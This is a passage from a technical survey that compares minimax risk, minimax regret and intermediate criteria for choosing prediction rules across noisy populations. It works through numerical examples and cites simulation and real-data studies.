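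Minimax regret has the same slow rate in that example, because its smallest worst regret is 0.25 instead of zero. If the learner estimates B's best coefficient as 1.04 instead of 1, it uses 0.52, and the worst regret rises by about 0.02, again roughly in proportion to the error. DRO can also learn quickly. With the two Gaussian hospitals, its regret is the squared error of a sample mean, which falls like 1/n. Minimax regret therefore has the clear advantage in Theorem 4 when some rule is nearly best on every population, which is also when the two criteria conflict least.

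### When minimax regret makes the lopsided trade

Agarwal and Zhang concede that the minimax-regret rule can do worse than the minimax-risk rule on some populations, as it does on the coin. They also give an example, shown below with their small constant set to 0.01, where they consider minimax risk arguably the right criterion.

| | Expected loss, population 1 | Expected loss, population 2 | Worst expected loss | Regret, population 1 | Regret, population 2 | Worst regret |
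|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rule 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rule 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects Rule 2 and minimax risk selects Rule 3. Compared with Rule 3, Rule 2 lowers the loss on population 1 by 0.01 and raises the loss on population 2 by 0.50. Critics of minimax risk object to the same kind of trade in the example of the constant and the coin, but this one is even more lopsided. Each criterion depends only on a maximum, so either can select a rule that greatly increases one population's loss to slightly reduce another's.

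Agarwal and Zhang say that this can happen in practice when the rules with the lowest losses differ greatly between populations, possibly because of overfitting. The smallest worst regret is then large (0.50 here), and another rule can do much better on one of the populations.

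## Criteria between the two

Minimax risk and minimax regret can each select a rule that greatly increases one population's loss to slightly reduce another's. Researchers have proposed several alternatives that change the amount subtracted from each population's loss, how much regret each population may have, or whether the worst population alone determines the choice. Each alternative requires choosing another quantity, and the selected rule can depend heavily on it.

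### Subtracting the loss of a fixed baseline

A chooser can remove noise without knowing any population's best achievable loss. It is enough to subtract the loss of one fixed rule, the baseline, because its loss on a population contains the same noise term as every other rule's. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, centre the outcomes so that they average zero and use the prediction 0 as the baseline. The *explained variance* of a linear rule θ on population k is then

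$$V_k(\theta) = E_k[y^2] - E_k[(y - x'\theta)^2].$$

Their criterion, *maximin explained variance*, picks the θ whose smallest V_k is largest. In the notation used earlier for linear rules, this is the same as

$$\min_\theta \max_k \big[(\theta-\beta_k)'\Sigma_k(\theta-\beta_k) - \beta_k'\Sigma_k\beta_k\big],$$

which no longer contains σ_k².

The practical motive is to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction. Predicting 0 has an explained variance of zero in every population, so the criterion never picks a rule that does worse than that in any of them. Minimax regret can pick such a rule. In one of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's examples, two independent inputs each have variance 1. The first has a coefficient of 1 in every population, and the second has a coefficient between −4 and 6. Their criterion gives the coefficients (1, 0), which explain a variance of 1 everywhere. Minimax regret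 gives (1, 1), which lowers the worst regret from 36 to 25 but has an explained variance of −8 where the second coefficient is −4.

*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes the maximin solution as the effect common to all groups. One way to compute it, called magging, is to fit each group separately and then average the fits, with weights that make the averaged fit's predictions as small as possible.

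Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tried the criterion on ten years of financial data, predicting the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from 60 recent price changes. Least squares on the pooled data predicted well at the start of the training period but much worse on later data, despite more than half a million training cases. The maximin rule, which treated three consecutive blocks of time as the groups, performed more evenly and did better on the later data. This comparison supports attending to the worst period, but it does not test the baseline against minimax regret.

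### The closest point and the centre

The two criteria have a simple geometric description when Σ_k is the same in every population. Each population's best coefficients are a point, and the weighted averages of these points form their convex hull. Mo and colleagues contrast maximin explained variance, which gives the point of the hull closest to the origin, with minimax regret, which gives the centre of the enclosing ellipsoid described earlier. With one input, the points lie on a line, and minimax regret gives the midpoint of their range.

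Mo and colleagues use this geometry to show how the baseline pulls the answer towards itself. Suppose two populations have coefficients 1 and −1, so that both criteria give 0. Now add d·x to every outcome, which raises both coefficients by d. Minimax regret gives d, but maximin explained variance gives

$$\mathrm{sign}(d)\,\max(|d| - 1,\, 0).$$

For d = 1.5, the coefficients are 2.5 and 0.5. The maximin rule is 0.5, with regrets of 4 and 0, and the minimax-regret rule is 1.5, with a regret of 1 on each population. But on the second population, the minimax-regret rule does worse than a constant prediction of 0, by 0.75, so someone who must justify replacing the constant prediction in that population has a reason to prefer 0.5.

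The maximin rule's pull toward the origin can leave the chooser without a useful rule. If 99 hospitals have a coefficient of 3 and one has a coefficient of 0, the maximin rule is 0. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero answer as a warning that standard regression may mislead. They also consider the pull an advantage, because adding a population either leaves the answer unchanged or moves it closer to the origin. If a population with coefficient 10 joins two with coefficients 1 and 2, the maximin rule stays at 1, but the minimax-regret rule rises from 1.5 to 5.5.

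Choosing a more sensible baseline does not solve the problem. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that if the baseline lies inside the convex hull, the criterion just returns the baseline, because any other rule would do worse on some population. The criterion therefore gives a new rule only when the baseline lies outside the hull, and that rule is the one in the hull nearest to the baseline.

### A baseline for several data sources

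Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea beyond linear rules. Their chooser has complete records from several source hospitals but only the inputs from the hospital that will use the model. They assume the relation between inputs and outcome there is some mixture of the relations at the sources. They call E[y² − (y − f(x))²] the *reward* and choose f to maximise its smallest value over these mixtures.

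Their Theorem 2.1 shows that the solution is a weighted average of the source models. The chooser can fit each source model by any machine learning method and find the weights afterwards. Wang and colleagues derive similar results for regret and raw loss. If every mixture is possible, the weights q in all three cases minimise

$$q'\Gamma q - q'c,$$

where Γ_kl is the average product of the predictions of source models k and l at the new hospital. For the reward, c is zero. For regret, c_l = Γ_ll, and for raw loss, c_l = Γ_ll + σ_l², so the noise enters only through raw loss. Take two sources with coefficients 1 and 3, an input with variance 1, and a second source whose noise variance is higher by 2. The reward gives a coefficient of 1, regret gives 2 and raw loss gives 2.5.

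Wang and colleagues prefer the reward partly because it stays easy to compute when the chooser restricts the mixtures to any convex set, whereas regret can become intractable. They also object that minimax regret can give the same answer however uncertain the chooser is. Suppose the chooser thinks the two sources have equal weight, give or take 0.1, so the new hospital's coefficient lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Minimax regret then gives 2 and the reward gives 1.8. If the margin doubles to 0.2, minimax regret still gives 2, but the reward gives 1.6.

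This objection is weaker than it looks, because the baseline alone determines which way the reward-based answer moves. If we subtract 4x from every outcome, the range becomes −2.2 to −1.8 and the reward-based answer is −1.8. Adding the 4 back gives 2.2, compared with 1.8 without the subtraction, although the chooser's uncertainty about the sources is the same.

### Scaling regret by how hard a population is to learn

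Agarwal and Zhang propose a version of minimax regret that divides each population's estimated regret by a scale c_w:

$$\min_{f \in F}\;\max_w\; \frac{\hat R_w(f) - \hat R^*_w}{c_w}.$$

Their motive is the problem noted earlier, that one hospital with few training cases weakens the guarantee for every hospital. The scale is larger for populations that the training data represent poorly, so the criterion tolerates more regret there. Theorem 7 covers bounded losses and uses c_w = σ̂_w + B_w/√n, where σ̂_w² is the average squared weight in the sample and B_w is the largest possible weight. With high probability, the learned rule's regret on each population w is then at most

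$$c_w \min_{f \in F}\max_{w'}\frac{R_{w'}(f)-R^*_{w'}}{c_{w'}} \;+\; d\cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}}+\frac{B_w}{n}\right).$$

The sampling term now depends on w's weights instead of the worst population's. When the loss is squared error and the menu is convex, Theorem 8 gives a faster rate, with c_w = B_w.

The gain is clearest in Corollary 9, which assumes that one rule is best on every population. The first term is then zero, and under squared error the regret on w is at most of order B_w d/n. If hospital A supplies 80 per cent of the training cases and hospital B 20 per cent, their weights are 1.25 and 5. Without scaling, the bound is of order 5d/n for both hospitals. Scaling reduces A's bound to order 1.25d/n and leaves B's unchanged.

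When no single rule is best for both hospitals, scaling the regrets lowers A's regret but raises B's. In the earlier linear example, the regrets are θ² on A and (1 − θ)² on B, and minimax regret gives θ = 0.5. Dividing A's regret by 1.25 and B's by 5 gives θ = 1/3, which lowers A's regret from 0.25 to 0.11 and raises B's from 0.25 to 0.44. More data would not change this, because the weights depend only on the hospitals' shares of the training data. Least squares on the pooled data would give θ = 0.2, so scaled regret brings back part of the dependence on those shares that minimax criteria avoid.

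### Averaging the k worst populations

A different response to a dominant population is to stop relying on a single maximum. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, minimise the average of the k largest expected losses:

$$\min_{f \in F}\;\max_{|I| = k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I} R_i(f).$$

Setting k = 1 gives group DRO. Setting k to the number of populations gives a plain average, which ignores noise. Values in between are meant to reduce the influence of outliers.

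Their example has 16 coins, one with a 0.5 chance of heads and 15 with chances of 0.86, 0.87 and so on up to 1. The task is to choose one forecast for all the coins, scored by squared error.

| Criterion | Forecast | Loss on the fair coin | Average loss on the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.098 |
| Average of the 5 worst | 0.80 | 0.340 | 0.082 |

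Compared with group DRO, minimizing the average of the five worst losses raises the fair coin's loss by 0.09 and lowers the other coins' average loss by 0.168. Most people would accept that trade, and it doesn't require estimating any benchmark.

The method reduces the fair coin's influence without identifying its loss as noise. If the list contained five fair coins instead of one, they would fill all five places and the forecast would return to 0.5, whereas the minimax regret forecast would stay at 0.75. Splitting one noisy hospital into five departments could have the same effect, so the result depends on how the chooser divides the data into groups. Averaging also reduces the influence of a group whose loss is high because the rule serves it badly, and worst-case methods are supposed to protect such a group.

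### Letting the permitted regret grow with distance

Some choosers have a forecast of the population and want to do well if it is right, without doing too badly if it is wrong. After criticising minimax regret for sometimes protecting less than the forecast-based decision, Kurtz and van Parys propose *globalized adversarial regret optimization*. Let 𝒫_γ be the set of populations within distance γ of the forecast. Their method finds the rule f with the smallest α for which

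$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_\gamma} R_P(f) \;-\; \min_{g}\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_\gamma} R_P(g) \;\le\; \alpha\,\varphi(\gamma) \quad\text{for every } \gamma.$$

The left side is the *adversarial regret*. It compares the rule with one chosen by someone who knows how wrong the forecast could be but not which population will arise. The chooser picks the function φ, which sets how fast the permitted regret grows with the error in the forecast. By design, no other rule, including the forecast-based decision, can have a lower adversarial regret at every distance.

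The benchmark is a worst-case loss for each distance rather than each population's own best achievable loss, so noise does not cancel completely. In the linear example, let A be the forecast and B a population with extra noise v that is possible only if the forecast is wrong. When v = 0.5, the smallest possible worst loss over A and B is 0.5625. With a constant allowance, the method sets θ² equal to (1 − θ)² + 0.5 − 0.5625, which gives θ = 0.469.

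| Extra noise v in B | Minimax risk | Minimax regret | Adversarial regret, constant φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noise changes the answer by 0.125 here, compared with 0.5 under minimax risk. If the chooser allows four times as much regret when the forecast is wrong, θ falls to 0.318 at v = 0.5, closer to the best rule for the forecast.

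Kurtz and van Parys's main theorem concerns data of unknown quality, such as records of which an unknown share is corrupt. For each possible share, an analyst can compute an estimate with an error margin, and larger shares require wider margins. The theorem sets φ equal to the best worst-case loss, so α limits the percentage by which the rule's loss exceeds that loss. If the loss is the distance between the estimate and the truth, then with high probability α is at most 1, so the error is at most twice the margin available to someone who knew the share (up to the fineness of the list of shares). The factor of two comes from the triangle inequality, because the analyst picks a point that lies in every set of values still consistent with the margins, and both this point and the truth are within one radius of the relevant set's centre.

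Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, use the same kind of ratio to combine a precise estimate that may be systematically wrong with a noisier one that is right on average. In data on newspapers and voter turnout, the precise estimate of the effect of an additional newspaper was 0.26 percentage points, and the noisier one was 0.43. Their combined estimate has a mean squared error at most 44 per cent higher than someone could achieve by knowing how large the systematic error could be. If researchers instead test for a systematic error and then choose one estimate, as is common, the mean squared error can be 118 per cent higher than that benchmark. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) applies the ratio to choosing weights for combining several estimates.

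A ratio works badly when the benchmark is close to zero. In the linear example, the best loss is zero if the forecast is right, so the ratio version allows no regret in that case and forces θ = 0, however large the loss on B is. Kurtz and van Parys accept that φ is a matter of judgement and that α may be large.

In Kurtz and van Parys's simulations, the task was to buy enough of 50 items at the lowest total cost when prices were uncertain. With normally distributed prices, versions with a growing allowance balanced average and worst cost better than the other methods. With occasional very high prices, the versions whose allowance grew fastest had almost the best average cost but a higher worst cost than most other methods. The comparison with minimax regret is less informative because they could only approximate it.

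### Weighting populations by probabilities

A Bayesian rejects the worst case altogether. The chooser assigns each population k a probability p_k and minimises

$$\sum_k p_k R_k(f).$$

The weights are fixed, so noise does not change which rule minimises this sum. A Bayesian therefore does not need to choose between loss and regret. In the linear example, a chooser who gives B a probability of 0.2 picks θ = 0.2.

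Each minimax rule is also the rule a Bayesian would choose under some set of probabilities for the populations. In the linear example, the probability of B is 0.5 under minimax regret and 0.75 under minimax risk at v = 0.5. A Bayesian can fairly ask why the noise in B should make B more likely.

The Bayesian approach requires probabilities for the populations on which the rule will be used, and each population's share of the training data may be a poor substitute. The losses must also be on a scale where a loss of 2 is twice as bad as a loss of 1. If the probabilities are badly wrong, the approach puts no limit on the damage on a neglected population. Someone who gives B a probability of 0.05 picks θ = 0.05 and has a regret of about 0.90 if B arises. Armstrong and colleagues cite the difficulty of eliciting such beliefs as one motive for their method.

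A range of probabilities is easier to defend than a single figure. A chooser might think B's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and minimise the largest average loss or regret over that range. Both criteria then give θ = 0.3, because the range excludes 0.5 and 0.75, the probabilities on which the two minimax rules depend. With a range of 0.1 to 0.6, minimising regret gives θ = 0.5 and minimising loss gives θ = 0.6. Even rough evidence about the populations can therefore remove most or all of the disagreement.

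A chooser can also minimise an average while limiting the regret on every population. Agarwal and Zhang find this approach in earlier work on *invariant risk minimisation*. If B's probability is 0.2 and the limit on regret is 0.36, the limit raises θ from 0.2 to 0.4, where B's regret equals the limit.

### Capping the worst loss

A chooser who cares about regret but cannot tolerate losses above some level c can combine the two criteria:

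$$\min_{f \in F}\max_P\,[R_P(f) - R^*_P] \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_P(f) \le c \text{ for every } P.$$

In the example of the constant and the coin, a cap of 0.30 on the worst loss allows both estimates, so the chooser picks 0.3, which has the lower worst regret. A cap of 0.27 rules out 0.3, whose worst loss is 0.29, so the chooser must pick 0.6, whose worst regret is seven times as large.

With more rules to compare, the chooser can see how much more they give up as the cap tightens. The table uses the linear example with v = 0.5.

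| Cap on expected loss | θ | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or higher | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.65 | 0.613 | 0.375 |
| 0.60 | 0.684 | 0.468 |
| 0.5625 | 0.750 | 0.5625 |

The first row is the minimax-regret rule and the last is the minimax-risk rule. Lowering the cap from 0.75 to 0.65 raises the worst regret by 0.125, and lowering it further to 0.5625 raises the worst regret by another 0.187. Armstrong and colleagues also offer versions of their estimate that limit the worst risk, building on compromises between robustness and precision that Hodges and Lehmann studied in 1952.

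Noise affects the capped rule only when the cap binds. Requiring R_P(f) ≤ c is the same as requiring a regret of at most c − R*_P, so a noisier population is allowed less regret. This is reasonable if c marks the point where serious harm begins, but an arbitrary cap would let noise influence the choice again without justification. In the linear example, no rule meets a cap below 0.5625. The chooser would then have to raise the cap, or record an input that reduces the noise in B or tells the two populations apart.

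## How much the two criteria differ in practice

In simulations where researchers set the noise, the rule chosen by minimax risk can have a worst-case regret several times that of the rule chosen by minimax regret. In records from 100 transplant centres, the two criteria did about equally well until the researchers added noise to one centre. The gap depends on which populations are noisy as well as on how noisy they are.

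### A simulation with 100 groups

Mo and colleagues simulated populations, each with its own linear relation between five inputs and an outcome. On average, four fifths of the populations have coefficients within a distance of 1 from (1, 3, 3, 3, 3), and the rest have coefficients within a distance of 3 from (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). The noise variance is 5 + s‖β‖², where ‖β‖² is the sum of a population's squared coefficients and s controls how much the noise variance differs between populations. The variance is 5 in every population at s = 0 and ranges from about 12 to 52 at s = 0.5.

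Each method was trained on 100 groups of 1,000 observations, and its worst regret was measured on 10,000 new populations drawn in the same way. As s increased from 0 to 0.5, the worst regret of group DRO rose substantially, while those of minimax regret, pooled least squares and maximin explained variance stayed roughly level.

With exact knowledge of every possible population, minimax regret always picks the centre, (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), and its worst regret is 9, the square of the largest distance. Minimax risk picks the same rule when s = 0. As s rises, its choice moves towards the populations with the largest coefficients, because they have the most noise.

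| s | Range of noise variance | Worst loss, minimax risk | Worst loss, minimax regret | Worst regret, minimax risk | Worst regret, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.125 | 6.7 to 16.8 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 8.4 to 28.6 | 30.3 | 37.6 | 21.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.375 | 10.2 to 40.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.9 to 52.1 | 52.1 | 61.1 | 36.0 | 9.0 |

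At s = 0.125, minimax risk lowers the worst loss by 4.3 and raises the worst regret by a similar amount, 5.7. At s = 0.5, it lowers the worst loss by 9 but raises the worst regret by 27, because the noisiest population alone now determines the rule. Pooled least squares, which ignores the differences between populations, would have a worst regret of 21.2 in this set-up, and minimax risk exceeds that from s = 0.25 onwards. The simulated values may differ from those in the table because 100 groups will rarely include the most extreme populations.

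The worst regret in the last row is four times as large under minimax risk as under minimax regret, which is the largest ratio possible when the loss is squared error and the inputs have the same distribution in every population. If r is the smallest achievable worst regret, every population's best rule lies within √r of the minimax-regret rule. The minimax-risk rule does too, because any rule farther away could be moved closer to all the best rules at once. It is therefore at most 2√r from any population's best rule, so its regret is at most 4r. The ratio can be larger if the input distribution differs across populations or the choice of rules is restricted. It was 7 in the example of the constant and the coin, where only two estimates were allowed.

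Comparing the rules by worst regret favours minimax regret. In Mo and colleagues' simulations, each method was best or nearly best on its own measure, and someone who cares about the worst expected loss would still prefer group DRO.

The simulation also links noise to the coefficients, so the noisiest populations all lie on one side of the centre. If every set of coefficients could instead occur with every level of noise, the worst population for any rule would have the coefficients furthest from that rule and the highest noise. Both criteria would then pick the centre, however much the noise varied.

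### Groups that record different tests

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* gives the argument for group DRO described earlier but trains its own model on regret. Its synthetic data allow a direct comparison of the two objectives. Each patient belongs to one of three classes, and each medical test gives a noisy reading of the same hidden features. All the patients come from one population, and the groups differ only in which tests they record.

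The researchers generated the data, so they could calculate the lowest log loss that any model could reach in each group. In the first design, the four groups have one test in common, and their lowest losses are 1.01, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.15, using natural logarithms. A model that gives each of the three classes a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10, so the first group's tests are almost useless. That group is the largest, with 4,000 patients, and the others have 1,000, 250 and 100. A version with extreme imbalance has 20,000, 2,000, 200 and 30 patients.

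In the second design, three groups have no tests in common, and their lowest losses are 1.01, 0.27 and 0.12. The first two groups have 3,000 patients each and the third has 100 or 30. The table shows the average worst regret over six runs.

| Design | Patients in smallest group | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Training on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test in common | 100 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.387 |
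| One test in common, extreme imbalance | 30 | 0.929 | 0.672 | 0.653 |
| No tests in common | 100 | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.124 |
| No tests in common | 30 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.195 |

In the first row, group DRO leaves the smallest group with a regret of 0.51 and a loss of about 0.66, and the largest group with a regret of 0.02 and a loss of about 1.03. Group DRO therefore keeps giving weight to the largest group, whose loss is higher but can hardly fall. The smallest group's regret would have to exceed 0.86, putting its loss above 1.01, before it became the worst group under group DRO.

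This explains why the two criteria nearly tie under extreme imbalance. Ordinary training leaves the smallest group with a regret of about 0.93, which puts its loss at about 1.08, the highest of the four groups. That group is now the worst off by both raw loss and regret. Neither objective can improve its results much further, because 30 patients are too few to learn from. Even training a separate model for each group leaves a worst regret of 0.831.

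The group's small size does not cause the tie by itself. The smallest group in the last row also has 30 patients, but its loss under ordinary training is only about 0.74. Because this is below 1.01, group DRO does not target that group and ends with a worst regret more than twice that of the other method.

The model in this study has separate input layers for each group, so one model could in principle come close to the lowest loss in all of them. The trade-off between groups comes from the limited amount of training they share. As in the earlier example of the two hospitals for adults and children, minimax risk allows avoidable errors in a less noisy population as long as a noisier one has a higher loss.

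The difference in the first row is only suggestive, because the standard deviation between runs was 0.16 for group DRO and 0.09 for training on regret. The differences in the last two rows are clearer. The design also favours training on regret, because the researchers chose noise levels that spread the lowest losses widely and gave the largest group the least informative tests. On three real medical datasets, where they had to estimate the lowest losses, training on regret had no consistent advantage.

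### Kidney transplants at 100 centres

Mo and colleagues also compared the methods on records of 41,799 patients whose kidney transplants had failed. The patients came from the 100 American transplant centres with the most complete data, each of which had between 210 and 1,255 patients. The methods had to predict the time from the transplant until the kidney failed or the patient died. The inputs included the patient's age, weight and other illnesses, and how long the donor kidney had been kept cold.

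The researchers held back 100 patients from each centre for testing and repeated the experiment 30 times. The centres differed somewhat in their best coefficients and their noise, but all four methods had similar worst regrets, and pooled least squares was slightly better than the rest.

One possible reason is that the centres' best rules were close together. In that case, the fourfold limit above matters more than the noise, because four times a small regret may still be small. The limit applies only roughly here, since the centres treat different mixes of patients. Chance may also have hidden some differences, because the worst regret is the largest of 100 estimates, each based on 100 test patients.

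Mo and colleagues then altered the data from the centre where the model's total error was largest. In one set of tests, they added random noise to that centre's outcomes, with a variance between 0 and 1 on their transformed time scale. The worst regret of group DRO rose much faster than that of the other methods. This agrees with the theory, but the test is severe because it adds noise to the centre already most likely to dominate the worst case.

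Another set of tests changed the same centre's coefficients, a change that better or worse care after the operation might cause. Pooled least squares and maximin explained variance got considerably worse, while minimax regret did at least as well as the other methods. Minimax regret was therefore a sensible precaution against both kinds of change, but it brought no measurable benefit on the original records.

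### Populations close to the training data

When the set of possible populations contains every population within some distance of the training data, that distance is often the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the cases in one population have to move to turn it into the other. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that minimax regret over such a set is often close to ordinary training. If the loss is smooth and the training data have a single best rule, then as the distance shrinks, the worst regret of ordinary training shrinks faster. For small distances, minimax regret can therefore improve on ordinary training only slightly.

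Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the two criteria choose the same decision at every distance when the loss is quadratic in the decision and the data together and the data can take any value. For example, suppose we estimate a mean under squared error, and the true population may lie up to a distance δ from the sample. The minimax-regret estimate is the sample mean, and its worst regret is δ². Minimax risk also picks the sample mean, because the worst expected loss of an estimate is (√L + δ)², where L is its average loss on the sample, and the sample mean has the smallest L.

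The methods can differ more when the loss has a kink. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's example, a newsvendor buys papers for 0.1 each and sells them for 2. Demand in the training data has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the true distribution may be up to a distance of 10 from the training distribution.

| Method | Papers ordered | Worst expected profit | Best expected profit | Worst regret |
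|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 116.64 | 167.36 | 206.08 | 6.02 |
| Minimax risk | 111.57 | 167.57 | 204.55 | 8.77 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Low demand reduces profit whatever the vendor orders, so the worst expected profit comes from distributions with low demand. The vendor therefore orders fewer papers under minimax risk than under ordinary training. Under minimax regret, the vendor orders more, because an unsold paper costs 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9. Choosing minimax risk over minimax regret raises the vendor's guaranteed profit by 1.02, about 0.6 per cent, and the worst regret by 5.70. Ordinary training also has a smaller worst regret than minimax risk.

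### When minimax risk does well in linear regression

Linear regression falls outside the quadratic result, because a prediction multiplies the coefficients by inputs that may themselves shift. With a single outcome, the worst expected loss of coefficients θ over populations within a distance ε is

$$\Big(\sqrt{L(\theta)} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}\Big)^2,$$

where L(θ) is the expected loss on the training population. Expanding the square gives a term that multiplies √L(θ) by √(1 + ‖θ‖²). Since L(θ) includes the noise, more noise means a heavier penalty on large coefficients. Noise can therefore change the minimax-risk rule even when there are no noisier groups to protect.

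The effect is small in simple cases. Suppose there is one input with variance 1, the outcome is the input plus noise, and ε is 0.1. The best coefficient on the training population is 1. Minimax risk also gives 1 if there is no noise, but about 0.93 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.87 if it is 4. These smaller coefficients have regrets of about 0.005 and 0.017 on the training population.

For comparison, *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* proves that for small ε the smallest achievable worst regret is about κε². With one input, κ is 1 plus the squared coefficient plus the ratio of the noise variance to the input's variance. Any rule in the example therefore has a worst regret of at least about 0.03 or 0.06. This minimum increases with the noise because a slight shift in the inputs can make part of the noise predictable, and the benchmark rule would use that part in its predictions.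 Noise can therefore affect minimax regret when the set contains every nearby population, although it does not affect regret when the populations are fixed groups.

With one outcome, the worst regret of minimax risk is always within a constant factor of κε². The same holds for any number of outcomes if ε is small compared with the spread of the least variable combination of inputs. For larger ε, the result depends on the *effective rank* of the noise, which is its total variance divided by its largest variance in any one direction. The effective rank is 200 if 200 outcomes have independent noise of equal size, and close to 1 if almost all the noise is in one outcome. Minimax risk remains within a constant factor of the best rate if the effective rank is low, but if it is high, the worst regret can be larger by the dimension-dependent factor mentioned earlier. That factor grows with the square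 root of the number of outcomes if there are at least as many inputs as outcomes.

An experiment in the same paper, with m inputs and m outcomes, shows how this happens. Each outcome equals its own input, plus noise with variance 1 for every outcome except the first, so the correct coefficient is 1 for each input. In the training data, however, the first input is too small by a factor of m^(1/4), so least squares gives it a coefficient of m^(1/4), which is 3.76 when m is 200. A robust method should rely less on the training data and give that input a smaller coefficient.

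The paper's formulas give the following regrets on the correct population, assuming unlimited data and ε = 1. Several rules tie under minimax regret, and the table uses the one that fits the training data best.

| Inputs and outcomes (m) | Ordinary training | Minimax risk | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 7.62 | 8.10 | 0.1 |

When m is 200, minimax risk keeps the first coefficient at 3.76. The other 199 outcomes have so much noise that the worst possible shift in the data affects only them, so reducing the first coefficient would not reduce the worst expected loss. If only one outcome had noise, minimax risk would reduce the first coefficient to about 0.5, and its regret would be about 0.4 instead of 8.10.

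In runs with finite samples, the minimax-risk rule's regret also grew with the dimension, while the minimax-regret rule's did not. A simpler method, least squares with a penalty based on the largest factor by which the coefficients can stretch any input, has the same theoretical guarantee as the minimax-regret rule. Its regrets in the two rows would be 0.05 and 0.003.

The ranking depends on the chooser's guess about ε. In runs with m = 200, the researchers gave each method a value of ε between 0.1 and 20 times the true limit. When the value was very small, all the methods performed much like ordinary training. The penalty method did best when the value was below the true limit, and minimax regret did best for most larger values. When the value was far too large, ordinary training beat all three robust methods, so a chooser who greatly overstates the uncertainty may do better with ordinary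 training than with either criterion.

The researchers also used real internet traffic records from 268 Czech institutions, using packet counts to predict how many bytes each institution transmitted. They halved one institution's packet counts in the training data. As the number of outcomes grew, minimax regret and the penalty method again did better than minimax risk and ordinary training, but by less than in the simulation. The researchers chose a task in which the effective rank of the noise grows with the number of outcomes, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

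### When to expect a difference

None of these studies measures how often noise changes the chosen rule in ordinary use. In the transplant and traffic data, the clear differences between the criteria appeared after the researchers altered the records. Someone with labelled groups can still check whether the criteria disagree in a particular case.

In linear regression and other convex problems, the minimax-regret rule also satisfies minimax risk if two conditions hold. The populations where its regret is largest must all have the same best achievable loss, and no other population can have a higher expected loss under the rule. Any other rule would have at least as much regret on one of the populations where regret is largest and, because their best achievable losses are equal, at least as much expected loss.

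The criteria come apart when three conditions hold together:

- The best achievable losses differ.
- Improving the rule for the noisy population makes it worse for another one, because the two need different predictions or compete for limited training.
- The noisy population has the highest expected loss under the rule that minimax regret would choose.

As in the earlier linear example, how much the two criteria disagree depends on how the difference in noise compares with the squared distance between the best rules. When outcomes are hard to predict, even modest differences in noise between hospitals may exceed that squared distance. Minimax risk may then select the noisiest hospital's best rule and still do little harm at the other hospitals, because all the hospitals' best rules are close together.

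## Whether the best achievable loss can be estimated

To use minimax risk, the chooser only has to measure each rule's loss on each population. Minimax regret also requires the best achievable loss on each population, which nobody observes. The chooser therefore subtracts an estimate of it, the *reference*, which will always be somewhat wrong. An error that is the same for every population doesn't affect the choice of rule, but one that differs between populations has exactly the same effect as noise left in the losses.

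### How an error changes the rule

In the earlier linear example, the regrets on populations A and B are θ² and (1 − θ)², and the chosen θ depends on how much noise the chooser subtracts. Let d be the noise that the references leave on B minus the noise that they leave on A. For d between −1 and 1, the chooser picks

$$\theta = \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

If both references are 0.3 too low, d is zero and the chooser still picks θ = 0.5. If only B's reference is 0.3 too low, the chooser picks θ = 0.65, which is what minimax risk would give if B had 0.3 more noise than A. If only B's reference is 0.3 too high, the chooser underestimates the regret on B and picks θ = 0.35. In each of the last two cases, the true worst regret rises from 0.25 to 0.42.

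Minimax risk sets every reference to zero, so d is the whole difference in noise. An imperfect reference therefore gives a smaller worst regret than minimax risk if its error is smaller than that difference. If B has a noise variance of 0.5 and A has none, any reference for B between 0 and 1 is better than no reference.

How much an error matters also depends on how far apart the best rules are. For two populations with the same distribution of inputs, let D² be the average squared difference between their best predictions. The weight on B's best rule is then 1/2 + d/(2D²), if this is between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues derive this formula for raw loss, but the printed version omits the 2 in the denominator. As with noise, a small error is enough to select one population's best rule when D² is small, but the regret then cannot exceed D².

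Proposition 4 of *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* gives a general bound. Let s be the largest reference error minus the smallest. The rule with the smallest estimated worst regret has a true worst regret at most s above the lowest achievable. In the linear example, s is the size of d, and for small errors the actual increase is about half of s.

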